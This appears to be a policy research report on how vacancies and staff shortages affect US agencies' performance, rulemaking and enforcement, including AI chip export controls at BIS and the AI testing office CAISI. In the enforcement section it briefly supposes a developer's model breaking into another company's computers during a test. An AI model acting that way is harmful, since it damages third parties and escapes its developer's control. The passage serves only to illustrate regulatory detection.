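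Survey respondents also rated how much effort various groups made to ensure that the agency had what it needed. Political appointees' effort fell most, by about 0.20 points for each year of vacancy, partly because an agency without a confirmed head has one fewer senior appointee to make the effort. Congressional committees' effort fell by about 0.11 points a year, which is more telling because a vacancy at the agency doesn't automatically reduce their effort. The estimate for the White House was also negative but too imprecise to rely on.

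### Vacancy and turnover

Long vacancies and frequent leadership changes are different problems, though people often treat them as the same. Piper and Lewis found almost no correlation between the length of a vacancy and the number of leadership changes across the agencies they studied. In one of their examples, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, confirmed or acting, during the first Trump administration, but the post was vacant for only about four months. In another, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had the same leader throughout, but that leader was never confirmed.

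Vacancies and turnover also relate differently to performance. In their models, Piper and Lewis found no clear link between turnover and performance. Richardson and colleagues found that, for a given length of vacancy, each additional person who had served in the post was associated with a performance score 0.09 to 0.12 higher.

Agencies do not necessarily benefit from losing their leaders. An agency that gets one nominee after another through the Senate probably has political support, which may be what raises its score. O'Connell's 2025 review also describes a study of US attorneys' offices in which higher turnover was associated with lower output, measured in total prison sentences per prosecutor. The safer conclusion is that the number of departures is a poor guide to how long an agency has gone without settled leadership.

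### Whether vacancies are the cause

Vacancies aren't randomly assigned to agencies, so studies have to rule out other explanations for their link to performance. A badly run agency might struggle to attract nominees, so that poor performance causes the vacancy. Piper and Lewis checked whether agencies with less skilled workforces under Obama had longer vacancies under Trump. They found a slight tendency in that direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The link between vacancies and performance also remained when they looked only at agencies with highly skilled workforces.

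An unmeasured factor could also cause both long vacancies and low ratings. Piper and Lewis calculated that, to eliminate the estimated effect, such a factor would have to explain more than about 26% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance, which seems a lot. It would need to explain only about 5% to make the effect statistically insignificant. It is easy to imagine a factor of that size, such as a hostile congressional committee or a scandal that scares off candidates.

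The estimates also depend a good deal on the choice of controls. Piper and Lewis's estimate nearly doubles when they add controls. Similarly, the raw correlation between vacancy and performance in the later study is only −0.11, and the estimated loss rises from about 0.08 points a year without controls to 0.14 with them.

The performance ratings also come from surveys, and respondents may have marked an agency down because they knew it had no confirmed head, whatever its actual results. Piper and Lewis argue that self-ratings should, if anything, understate the harm, because executives who are running an agency during a vacancy have an interest in praising it. That is plausible, but executives who resent being left without a head could just as easily be too harsh. The self-ratings also match other measures only loosely. Among agencies with Senate-confirmed heads, their correlation with employees'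 assessments of how their units performed during the pandemic was 0.15.

Party loyalty is less of a worry. Republican officials gave somewhat higher marks than Democrats during a Republican administration, but the two groups mostly agreed on which agencies were good. When Richardson and colleagues dropped the few agencies on which they clearly disagreed, the link with vacancies became slightly stronger. The low response rate is harder to assess. It would distort the comparison only if respondents and nonrespondents judged agencies with vacancies differently, which nobody can observe directly.

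Finally, the evidence comes from one administration, which had unusually many vacancies and a president who said of acting officials, "I sort of like 'acting.' It gives me more flexibility". The survey was also conducted during a pandemic. A modest harmful effect is still most likely, because the result holds across two sets of raters and staff report the weaker planning and outside support that the theory predicts. But the estimate of 0.14 points a year is best read as a rough indication of the effect's size.

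### When an acting head may do better

Mendelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Effects of Senate Confirmation Delays in the Agencies*, argues that the harm from vacancies is easy to exaggerate. Confirmation delays mostly affect assistant secretaries, so the vacant post usually has a confirmed cabinet secretary above it. Career civil servants do much of the policymaking anyway. When one of them becomes acting head, they may know more about the agency's rules and enforcement than a generalist appointee would. The chance to lead may also persuade experienced people to stay.

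O'Connell's 2025 review describes a study of 42 agencies in which senior employees were at times slightly more satisfied with their jobs while the top post was vacant. Other research has found that programmes run by career managers outperform comparable ones run by political appointees. Mendelson accepts, however, that delays in filling posts cost agencies resources and increase turnover among managers.

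Piper and Lewis's results are compatible with much of this argument. They compare a confirmed appointee with a temporary replacement, and say explicitly that a permanent career official might do better than either. The temporary status of the job seems to cause the harm. The link between vacancies and performance was much the same when they accounted for whether the acting head was a career official or a political appointee, so expertise at the top doesn't seem to remove the problem on average.

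Individual agencies can differ widely from the average, however. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the Commerce Department, went roughly two years without a confirmed head, yet its own executives still gave it some of the highest ratings. It publishes economic statistics on a regular schedule, and a competent temporary head can keep such work going.

A delay may also help the agency later if the president uses the time to find a better candidate. Neither study could detect that benefit, because both measured performance at a single moment and would have captured only the harm from the delay.

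### When a president wants the vacancy

Kinane suggests that presidents may leave posts vacant on purpose. Appointing an acting official lets a president fill a post at once and avoid a fight in the Senate. A president who wants an agency to do less may be content to leave an important post empty. In the 2019 draft, Kinane tested both ideas, using the president's budget requests to judge whether he wanted each agency to grow or shrink.

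There is modest evidence that presidents rely more on interim officials when they want an agency to expand, and weak evidence that they leave more posts empty when they want it to contract. In posts with real influence over policy, the estimated probability of an interim official was 8.3% when the president wanted expansion and 7.3% when he wanted contraction. The probability of an empty post was 7.3% under contraction and 6.3% under expansion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to O'Connell, the published article supports the prediction about empty posts only for the years before the 1998 Vacancies Act.

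A president who leaves a post vacant to weaken an agency may also weaken it in other ways, such as cutting its budget, and that damage would then be wrongly attributed to the vacancy. Piper and Lewis looked separately at agencies that handled the president's priorities and at those with an ideological reputation opposed to his. Vacancies were associated with lower ratings in both groups, so the pattern doesn't come only from agencies that the president wanted to fail.

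The remedy also depends on why the post is vacant. Faster confirmation would help an agency whose nominee is stuck in the Senate, but it wouldn't help when the president prefers not to nominate anyone.

### Offices whose heads do not need confirmation

The findings apply most directly to NIST, BIS and CISA, and less directly to CAISI, whose director does not need Senate confirmation. Piper and Lewis excluded agencies that have a permanent, non-confirmed head working under a confirmed appointee, and suggested that future research study them. O'Connell's 2025 review also excludes vacancies in non-confirmed jobs.

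Richardson and colleagues included 24 agencies of this type, but they measured vacancies in the confirmed post above. Under their method, CAISI would count as having a vacancy if NIST had no confirmed director, but not if only CAISI's own top job were vacant. Neither study therefore measures the effect of a missing CAISI director.

Some of the reasoning should still apply to CAISI, because it depends on what people expect rather than on Senate confirmation. The Commerce Department could replace a temporary head of CAISI at any time. Engineers might hesitate to spend a year on new tests that the next director could drop, and a developer might put off negotiating a new access agreement. Testing a model with existing methods during a 30-day window is more like producing the Bureau of Economic Analysis's regular statistics, and a capable deputy could probably run it. By this reasoning, a leadership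 vacancy would do the most harm to a young office that still has to build its methods, recruit specialists and win companies' trust.

Piper and Lewis also found hints that vacancies do more damage in agencies with a high proportion of professional staff, though they had too few cases to be confident. Almost any AI testing office would have a high proportion of such staff.

Vacancies may weaken political control less than they weaken planning. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Strategy and Consequences of the "Broken" Appointments Process*, found that vacancies reduced officials' sense of presidential influence less in agencies overseen by several layers of political appointees. CAISI's superiors at NIST and the Commerce Department could keep giving it instructions while nobody inside the office had the standing to plan two years ahead.

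## How staff shortages slow and weaken rulemaking

Even an agency with a permanent head needs specialists to write a rule, and the process can stall at any stage where the right person is missing. But agencies and presidents also delay rules on purpose, and outsiders often can't tell whether a delay was deliberate or caused by a staff shortage. The best evidence links stronger workforces with faster rules, but none of it comes from AI oversight, and the size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure makes it look.

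### From first draft to final text

Political leaders usually decide which rules an agency will write. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, used answers from 492 federal executives involved in rulemaking, from the same 2020 survey that supplied the performance ratings in the vacancy studies. In agencies under the president's direct control, the executives said that political appointees, the White House and its budget office had the most influence over the agenda. Career staff had less influence and mainly advised on which options were workable. Setting the agenda therefore requires an agency head or someone who can speak for one.

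Career specialists then collect evidence, consult the people affected and compare possible rules. The team that studied how to protect Pacific sardines included a marine biologist, a zoologist, an environmental scientist and an economist, and lawyers still had to turn its work into a regulation. Mistakes in this technical analysis can end up in the final rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once had to amend a rule on burning hazardous waste because a faulty formula implied that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of the residue a day.

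Economists estimate what a rule will cost and whether its benefits justify that cost. Agencies must also estimate the effect on small businesses. Poor estimates can have causes other than a shortage of economists. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, a study of health and homeland security rules, found that orders from above and deadlines set by Congress reduce both the ability and the incentive to do this analysis well.

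Lawyers draft the text of a proposed rule, and an official with the necessary authority approves it for publication. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the more important proposals before they are published and again before they become final. If another department objects, the review normally continues until the two sides settle the matter. Analysts can explain the draft to OIRA, but only someone with authority over the agency's position can offer a concession. OIRA can also run short of staff, and earlier research found that it takes longer to review rules when it has fewer employees.

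The public then comments on the proposal, and the agency must answer every significant point. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed its tobacco rules in the 1990s, it received more than 710,000 comments. It rented warehouse space and hired dozens of temporary workers to read them in two shifts. Few rules attract that many comments, but an agency can lose a lawsuit by failing to answer a single important one. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked an EPA rule partly because the agency had not properly answered an objection.

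After the staff revise the text and OIRA clears it, the agency's head or a properly authorised deputy approves the final rule. Government lawyers may then have to defend it in court, with help from the specialists who know why the agency made its choices. In early 2025 a Justice Department lawyer told a judge that the branch handling many such cases had lost half its staff while receiving about 80 new lawsuits. A federal appeals court held in 1995 that "understaffing is not a defense to a violation of principles of administrative law".

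### Scoring an agency's ability to write rules

A simple headcount would rank a large law-enforcement agency above a small regulator full of experienced rule-writers. Bednar wanted a better measure and built one from more than 115 million federal personnel records, covering white-collar employees from 1998 to 2021. The government gives every job a standard occupational code. Bednar read the official descriptions and picked out occupations that involve making policy or doing scientific research, then calculated five figures for each agency in each year:

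- the number of employees in those occupations;
- the share of them with a college degree;
- their average length of government service;
- their average salary, adjusted for inflation;
- their share of the agency's white-collar workforce.

Salary is a proxy for the ability to recruit and keep good people. The last figure is a rough proxy for good organisation, on the assumption that an agency with many policy staff is organised around policy work. A statistical model combined the five figures into one score, giving more weight to those that best separated agencies from one another. This produced 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies, ranging from −2.38 to 3.59, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.68.

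The results look sensible. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission score high, while the Department of Homeland Security, which had no central policy office until 2005, scores low. Bednar found that the scores broadly agreed with survey-based measures and stayed similar when rebuilt with different indicators. Ranking agencies by the number of policy employees would almost reverse the order, putting Homeland Security near the top.

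A lawyer and a machine-learning engineer count the same in the scores if both have degrees, similar pay and similar years of service, even though the difference between them is the most important one for AI. The scores also omit borrowed staff and contractors, on whom a small technical office may depend heavily.

It is also debatable whether long government service should count as a strength. In *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, Liu matched officials' careers with the progress of their rules from 1999 to 2023. Experience outside government was associated with more proposals becoming final and fewer unexpected delays, but experience inside government was not. If that holds for AI, an office staffed by recent recruits from industry could write rules better than its score would predict. However, the finding is a correlation, and agencies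 may give outsiders different kinds of rules to work on.

### How much capacity matters

Bednar then tracked 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished 64% of them before the term ended, on average about ten months after publishing the proposal. Those ten months exclude the time spent preparing the proposal, when a shortage of engineers may hurt most.

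The main model estimates how quickly agencies complete unfinished rules. It controls for each agency's rulemaking workload, political distance from the president, legal independence and number of staff who manage contracts. Bednar measured capacity before each president took office so that a president strengthening a favoured agency could not distort the result.

Bednar reports that an agency one standard deviation above average in capacity was 57% more likely to finish a pending rule at any given moment, and one a standard deviation below average was about 26% less likely. These figures seem to describe an agency that shares the president's politics and has almost no legal independence. The model lets the effect of capacity vary with both, and its published coefficients imply a weaker effect elsewhere. The effect of one extra point of capacity is

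0.57 − 0.07 × political distance − 0.19 × independence.

At the average values of 2.04 and 0.86, this comes to about 0.26. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 0.68 and converting to a percentage implies that an agency with capacity one standard deviation above average finishes rules about 20% faster than average, and an agency one standard deviation below finishes them about 16% slower. This assumes the variables entered the model on the scales Bednar describes. In an earlier test of the same scores, which covered only significant rules, the differences were 12% and 10%, so the smaller figures are easier to believe as a general estimate.

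A 20% higher rate of completion increases the number of finished rules by less than 20%. If an average agency finishes 64% of its proposals within a term, the higher rate would raise that share to roughly 71%, and a 16% lower rate would reduce it to about 58%. With Bednar's larger figures, the shares would be about 80% and 53%.

| Capacity | Approximate share finished, using average agency conditions | Approximate share finished, using Bednar's headline figures |
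|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 71% | 80% |
| Average | 64% | 64% |
| One standard deviation below average | 58% | 53% |

High-capacity agencies also start more rules. The overall average was between 15 and 16 significant rules proposed in a four-year term, and an agency one standard deviation above average in capacity proposed about nine more. Presidents may prefer to give work to agencies that can finish it. If so, a staff shortage can prevent a rule from ever being proposed, and a study of delayed proposals would not include that rule.

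White House pressure doesn't seem to make up for missing staff. In the model covering all rules, a president's political agreement with an agency and legal control over it made little difference when the agency had low capacity. The pattern was less clear when Bednar looked only at agencies under direct presidential control, such as BIS. Still, an order to write a rule would probably achieve little if nobody in the agency could do the analysis.

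These comparisons are between agencies. Capacity changed too little from year to year for Bednar to test whether the same agency slowed down after losing staff. High-capacity agencies could also have simpler rules or clearer laws, differences the controls may not capture. The study also doesn't measure the quality of rules. It would count a flawed rule that a weak agency published on time as a success, even if the agency lost in court two years later.

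### Expertise and political agreement

When an agency has several people who could write a rule, its leaders seem to care much more about expertise than party. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) links 35,657 rules from 1997 to 2023 to 14,848 officials in charge of them. It uses voter registration records to identify the party affiliation of 56% of these officials. Of those, 63% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 16% independents.

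Officials counted as experts if they specialised in the part of the federal regulations that a rule would change. An official in the right department who had neither this expertise nor the president's party affiliation had about a 0.36% chance of being chosen to work on a particular rule. Expertise added about 6.8 percentage points, making selection roughly 20 times as likely. Sharing the president's party added only about 0.04 points.

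Rules moved more slowly and faced more court challenges when the officials in charge were not politically aligned with the president. In any month, an agency had a 3.8% chance of completing or withdrawing an unfinished rule. That chance was about 0.35 percentage points higher if all the officials in charge shared the president's party than if none did. White House review, which averaged 71 days, was about a week shorter under aligned officials. Opponents challenged a quarter of major rules in court, but the probability of a challenge was 7 to 9 percentage points lower when the officials in charge were aligned.

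The comparison is stronger than a contrast between Democrats and Republicans because, for speed, the researchers could follow the same rule as its officials or the president changed. But it can't show whether officials who disagreed with the president were obstructing a rule, checking it more carefully or finding it harder to agree with their superiors. The later version of *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) still found slower rules and more lawsuits under such officials. It concluded that agency leaders usually choose expertise over political agreement when they can't have both.

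Departments often have little choice of experts when writing rules. For 25% of the rules in the 2025 analysis, the department had no available expert. It had a politically aligned expert for 57%. For the remaining 18%, none of its available experts was politically aligned, so insisting on political agreement would have left those rules without an expert. Bellodi and colleagues estimate that excluding everyone misaligned with the president would remove 36% of the government's rulemaking expertise.

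This could be a bigger problem in AI, where a department may have only two or three people who understand a technical question. Excluding one of them for political reasons could create a shortage that would barely show in a headcount. The study identifies expertise from work on particular regulations, so its measure might also miss suitable AI experts, such as someone who has built frontier models but never worked on a regulation.

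### When delay is deliberate

Staff who know how to finish a rule quickly also know how to delay one. Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, a study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, found that agencies moved much more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to oppose them, and hurried when conditions were favourable. Opponents can overturn a finished rule, so an agency may prefer to wait for an election or a change in Congress.

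Potter found that the complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern. This is evidence against the idea that agencies were merely taking more care with difficult work, but it doesn't rule out staff shortages as a cause. An agency facing a hostile Congress may also lose money and staff, which would slow its rules further.

Delay can also come from disagreement inside the agency. *Divided Agencies* (2022) considers whether appointees distrust drafts from civil servants with different views, and whether civil servants drag their feet on policies they dislike. New presidents also delay rules that are already final. Brookings' *Regulatory delay across administrations* reports that George W. Bush delayed 44 of the 308 economically significant rules from Clinton's last year (14%), while Obama delayed 9 of the 418 from Bush's last year (2%). A shortage of rule-writers wouldn't explain those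 delays, since the rules were already written.

Bednar and Potter can both be right, because staffing limits how fast an agency can finish a rule and politics affects whether it tries to. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know which rules slowed down and at what stage.

| Evidence | More likely with a shortage | More likely with deliberate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules are late | Many rules, including minor corrections that nobody opposes | Mainly rules with powerful opponents |
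| When the pace changes | After specialists leave or arrive | After an election or a change in political support |
| Where work stops | Before a task that needs a scarce skill | After the staff have finished a usable draft |
| What staff do meanwhile | They work on other urgent tasks | They have time to continue, but leaders tell them to wait |

A delay alone doesn't show whether an agency lacks the people to finish a rule or wants to hold it back. A finished draft might be waiting because the agency has no permanent head, for example. The best evidence would come from a loss of staff unrelated to the agency's policies. A researcher could then compare the agency's rules before and after the loss, preferably against those of a similar agency that kept its staff.

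It is hard to find cases where a staff shortage slowed rulemaking independently of politics, because leaders sometimes cause shortages deliberately. The Bureau of Land Management lost 34% of its headquarters employees with at least 25 years' experience after the first Trump administration announced that it would move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado. Employees said the loss delayed policy and guidance. But one official in the parent department called the cuts "an intentional effort to hobble the agency", which would make the shortage part of a political strategy.

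### The AI chip export rules

Bednar's study measures time from the public proposal, a step BIS can usually skip. Export-control law exempts BIS from the normal notice-and-comment requirements, so it often publishes an "interim final rule", which can take legal effect before the public comments. It used this procedure for the January 2025 diffusion rule and the November 2026 remote-access rule. A staff shortage at BIS would therefore be most likely to cause delay before publication, when outsiders can see very little.

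The shorter procedure still requires most of the same skills. Engineers must choose a measure of chip performance that covers the intended products but not ordinary computers. Lawyers must define who needs a licence, and other departments must have a chance to object. BIS also has to process licences and carry out inspections, so a new rule can add work for people who are already busy.

The Biden administration published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies could import advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, faced the strictest controls. It also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule's requirements.

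On 13 May BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries outside the most favoured group. BIS did not cite a lack of staff in the announcement. Under Secretary Kessler, whom the Senate had confirmed in March, led BIS by then, so a vacancy at the top can't explain the decision.

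The timing of the original rule fits the usual rush to finish work before a president leaves office, but it doesn't show whether BIS had enough engineers or whether haste harmed the analysis. The published rule identifies the responsible agency but doesn't specify how many people worked on each part or how much of the design came from the White House. Critics called the rule too complicated, which could be due to rushed drafting or just as easily to an ambitious policy covering almost every country.

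The remote-access rule took longer. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent computing power from data centres abroad, and earlier BIS advice cast doubt on whether export law covered this. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

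Regulating the chips may have let BIS avoid treating remote access itself as an export. The legal difficulty of treating it that way may explain the delay. Officials may also have been waiting to see whether the House's remote-access bill would become law. A shortage of technical staff is another possible cause, but there is no public evidence that it delayed this rule.

BIS's internal records could answer the question by showing when leaders asked for a draft, when engineers first joined the team, how long other departments took to respond, and whether a finished text waited for approval. The same kinds of records for the promised replacement to the diffusion rule would be especially useful, because BIS could announce within months that it would stop enforcing the old rule, but designing a new one would require nearly the whole team.

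## What happens to inspection and enforcement when staff are few

After BIS finishes a rule on AI chips, its staff still have to find the companies that break it. A company faces few consequences for a breach until an agency has detected it, investigated it, proved it, imposed a penalty and defended that penalty on appeal. Each step needs staff, often with different people doing each one, so a shortage at any step can let a company escape. Research on American banks shows that firms take more risks when fewer officials watch them. The evidence on AI is much thinner, and with export controls it is hard to tell whether an agency failed to act because it lacked staff or because it chose not to.

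### From a suspicion to a penalty

Suppose the law requires a developer to report serious incidents, but it says nothing when one of its models breaks into another company's computers during a test. An agency might hear about it from the victim or an employee, but its staff have to read the tip and recognize that it matters. Investigators must then demand records and interview engineers, preferably before the developer deletes its logs on its usual schedule.

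To prove that a company broke the rules, technical staff have to reconstruct what its model did and respond to the company's experts. Lawyers and the head of the agency decide the penalty. If the company appeals, the agency needs the same specialists again, perhaps years later, when some of them may be working for the industry.

A company that cared only about money would compare its gain from breaking the rule with the penalty it could expect:

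expected penalty = chance of a penalty that survives appeal × size of the penalty

The chance of a lasting penalty is the product of the chances at each step. In the invented example below, a company would save $20 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $100 million. The percentage for each step assumes that the agency has completed the steps before it.

| Step | Chance of success with full staff | Chance of success with half the staff |
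|---|---|---|
| Detect the breach | 50% | 30% |
| Complete the investigation | 80% | 60% |
| Prove the breach | 80% | 70% |
| Impose the fine | 90% | 90% |
| Win the appeal | 90% | 90% |
| **All five steps** | **26%** | **10%** |
| **Expected penalty** | **$26 million** | **$10 million** |

The company is better off running the test when the regulator is fully staffed, but halving the regulator's staff makes skipping it the better choice. The expected penalty falls by about 60%, even though no single step's chance of success falls by as much as half, because the reductions multiply across steps. Hiring enough people to bring detection back to 50% would raise the expected penalty only to $17 million, which is still too low to make running the test worthwhile. The extra cases would also go to the same overworked investigators.

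A legislature could try to make up for missing staff with bigger fines. In this example, the fine needed would rise from at least $77 million with full staff to at least $196 million with half the staff. But the law usually caps fines, including those the EU's AI Office can impose, and a larger fine gives a company more reason to fight it in court.

Real companies don't know these probabilities, and many would obey the rule anyway or worry about their reputation. The formula also understates how much time matters in AI. A company that gained a few months' lead over its competitors may consider a fine four years later cheap, and the fine can't undo a serious accident.

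### When the supervisors stayed in Little Rock

This reasoning is hard to test on real agencies because they usually send more inspectors to the firms that worry them most. A simple comparison can therefore make inspection look useless or even harmful. Researchers need cases in which staffing changed for reasons unrelated to the firms.

In 1983, the federal body that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly made home loans) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. The official reason was better transport, including Dallas's airport. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 associations between them.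 Later in the decade, three associations per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

Congress had recently let these lenders take on riskier business, such as commercial property and construction loans. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the roughly 170 federally chartered associations in the district with others across the country that followed the same federal rules. Before the move, the share of assets in risky property investments had followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards it rose more in the district with almost no supervisors, by about 5 percentage points in the simplest model and about 3.5 with controls for local conditions and the lenders' finances.

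By the end of 1985 the gap had grown to more than 7 percentage points. The average association's capital was then about 3.5% of its assets, so losing a fifth of those extra investments would have wiped out roughly 40% of that capital.

The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana during these years does not seem to explain the rise in risky lending. Arkansas produced little oil, yet risky lending rose there too, relative to neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the result. Commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no similar pattern.

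The rise stopped after the other districts agreed in early 1986 to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six weeks. Many associations had their first full examination in two or three years, and enforcement actions rose 76% above the previous year's level. Staff also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Someone looking only at the district's 1984 enforcement record might have thought its associations were obeying the rules, because a small number of penalties can result from either compliance or a lack of inspection.

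Having too few supervisors also made failures more expensive. The published version of the study (2021) found that insolvent institutions stayed open longer, which left the public insurance fund with more bad assets.

This is probably the best evidence that a loss of oversight staff changes how firms behave. But it comes from an almost total collapse, so it is weak evidence about an office that loses one engineer in ten. Savings associations also had an unusual reason to gamble, because the government insured their deposits. The closest parallel with AI is that the lenders had just entered markets their managers barely understood, and expanded further into those markets within months of losing their supervisors.

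### What more hours of supervision achieve

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) is a better guide to ordinary shortages, which are smaller. It uses internal records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. The average company received around 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one supervisor working full time.

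Supervisors spent far more time on troubled banks, so the researchers looked for differences in hours that did not come from a bank's own condition. They used three:

- A bank received less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district needed more.
- The largest banks in a district received more attention than equally large banks that ranked lower in a different district.
- Small, healthy banks needed an examination only every two years, so their hours dropped predictably in the year after one.

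Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the reduction is about 8 points. These figures may be too high. The model uses the logarithm of hours, and they seem to treat a doubling as one full unit on that scale, when it is about 0.7. With that corrected, the average reduction would be about 1.6 points, still close to a third of the average risk.

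"Severe stress" means that a bank either failed or got one of the two worst supervisory ratings. Because supervisors assign those ratings, extra hours of supervision could change the rating without changing the bank's condition. But more supervision also went with fewer failures and fewer cases of very low profits, which don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. All three ways of isolating the effect gave results in the same direction, although the result for failures was not statistically clear when the researchers used only the workload at other banks.

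The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half after the financial crisis of 2007–09, but mostly too late. By the researchers' measure, supervisors were most pressed for time from 2009 to 2011, and the pressure didn't return to its 2006 level until 2014. If the Federal Reserve had started 2007 with its 2014 staffing, bank distress would have been about 10% lower over the following years. An agency that starts hiring when an emergency begins may get its new staff after the worst has passed.

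Reassigning supervisors also left some banks riskier. After 2008, supervisors roughly doubled their hours at large banks and cut their hours at small banks by about a fifth. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones. This may still have been the right choice, since the failure of a large bank does more harm to everyone else. An AI office faces a similar choice when one developer has a serious incident. If it assigns its few engineers to that case, nobody is left to examine the other developers' models.

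Eisenbach and colleagues also roughly estimated whether more supervision would save more than it cost. In 2017, a 1% larger supervision budget would have cost the Federal Reserve $16 million and reduced expected bankruptcy costs by about $270 million. Even if two other banking agencies had also needed 1% more, the total cost would have been $47 million.

These amounts do not carry over to AI. Bank supervisors have decades of comparable accounts, an agreed rating scale and enough failures to learn from. An office that oversees a handful of AI developers has none of these, so it could not easily calculate what another thousand hours would achieve. But for any supervisor whose staff is fixed in the short run, a problem at one firm takes attention away from the rest.

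### Reviewers with a sudden pile of work

An agency's workload can also jump while its staff stays the same. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must review each listed company's regular reports at least once every three years. It also reviews documents for share offerings and takeovers, which come in unpredictable waves. When reviewers have doubts about a company's disclosures, they send it a comment letter, and the exchange can last several months, as Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews* explains.

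Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2019), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, compared SEC comment letters on companies' regular reports from ordinary periods with those sent during unusually heavy waves of deals. The letters from the busy periods were worse on measures of the work that went into them, their content and companies' responses. In the quarter after the SEC closed these reviews, some investors also had a greater information advantage over others, and share prices reacted less to the companies' earnings.

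The design is useful because a company filing its annual report doesn't control how many other firms are planning takeovers. But deals often cluster when markets are booming, which could affect share prices in other ways. A weaker letter also doesn't necessarily mean that a fraud was missed.

*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* had a more reassuring result, finding no evidence that SEC reviewers missed more of the serious problems when they were busy. They have a busy season every year because more than 70% of companies end their financial year in December. During it, they sent fewer letters and took longer to send them, but concentrated on the most serious cases.

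The difference may be that SEC managers know when the busy season is coming and can plan for it, while a wave of deals takes them by surprise. If so, AI offices have more to worry about, because developers choose their own release dates and two or three may offer new models for testing in the same month. An incident can add to the work without notice.

A staff shortage may first appear as delays. The SEC normally publishes its letters some weeks after closing a review. Jenkins (2025) reported that this lag grew from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August. The longer lag doesn't prove that the reviews got worse, and outsiders can't see how many reviews the staff carried out or which concerns they chose not to raise.

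### Export controls on AI chips

BIS tries to stop forbidden exports before and after shipment. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, and officials check who the buyer is and what the chips are for. BIS officers posted abroad can visit a buyer before or after delivery, in what the agency calls an end-use check. Its agents also investigate suspected smuggling.

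Chips are hard to inspect. An officer can count them in a data centre, but the owner may move them a week later, and an officer who covers several countries can't return often. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds another problem. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. To enforce the rule, BIS has to learn who is renting the computing power, possibly through a chain of intermediaries. Counting machines won't reveal this, so BIS needs someone who can read a data centre's usage records.

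How well fines deter smuggling depends heavily on the chance of detection. American law limits the civil fine for an export violation to twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. A smuggler who makes $3 million on a $10 million shipment risks a fine of up to $20 million. Even at that maximum, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of a lasting penalty is above 15%. Prison sentences and bans on future exports add to the deterrent, but they also depend on BIS catching the smuggler.

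In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had given BIS. According to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, this was 10.5% of the agency's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. Six Democratic senators called the decision illegal and warned it would impair enforcement. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also questioned the administration's authority to accept only part of the emergency funding. These predictions and legal objections don't show how many inspections BIS cancelled. In its 2027 *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the Senate Appropriations Committee promises "targeted investments" in BIS and several trade agencies.

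Companies complain most about licences. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which many members reported long delays. Of the affected firms, 82% said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The survey covers many goods besides AI chips, and the firms would benefit from faster approval because they want to sell to China.

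Like a late rule, such a backlog could come from a staff shortage or from leaders who would rather delay than openly refuse. Either way, the delay falls mainly on companies that obey the law, since smugglers don't wait for licences. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports on a June 2026 bill that would reform the licensing system and set up technical advisory committees. The committees could bring in outside knowledge, but BIS officials would still have to decide on the applications.

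Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry. That may save officials' time in the short run, but BIS could lose some leads, because an honest exporter may be the first to notice a suspicious order. Companies that can't get an answer about a complicated rule are also more likely to break it by accident, which makes more work for investigators.

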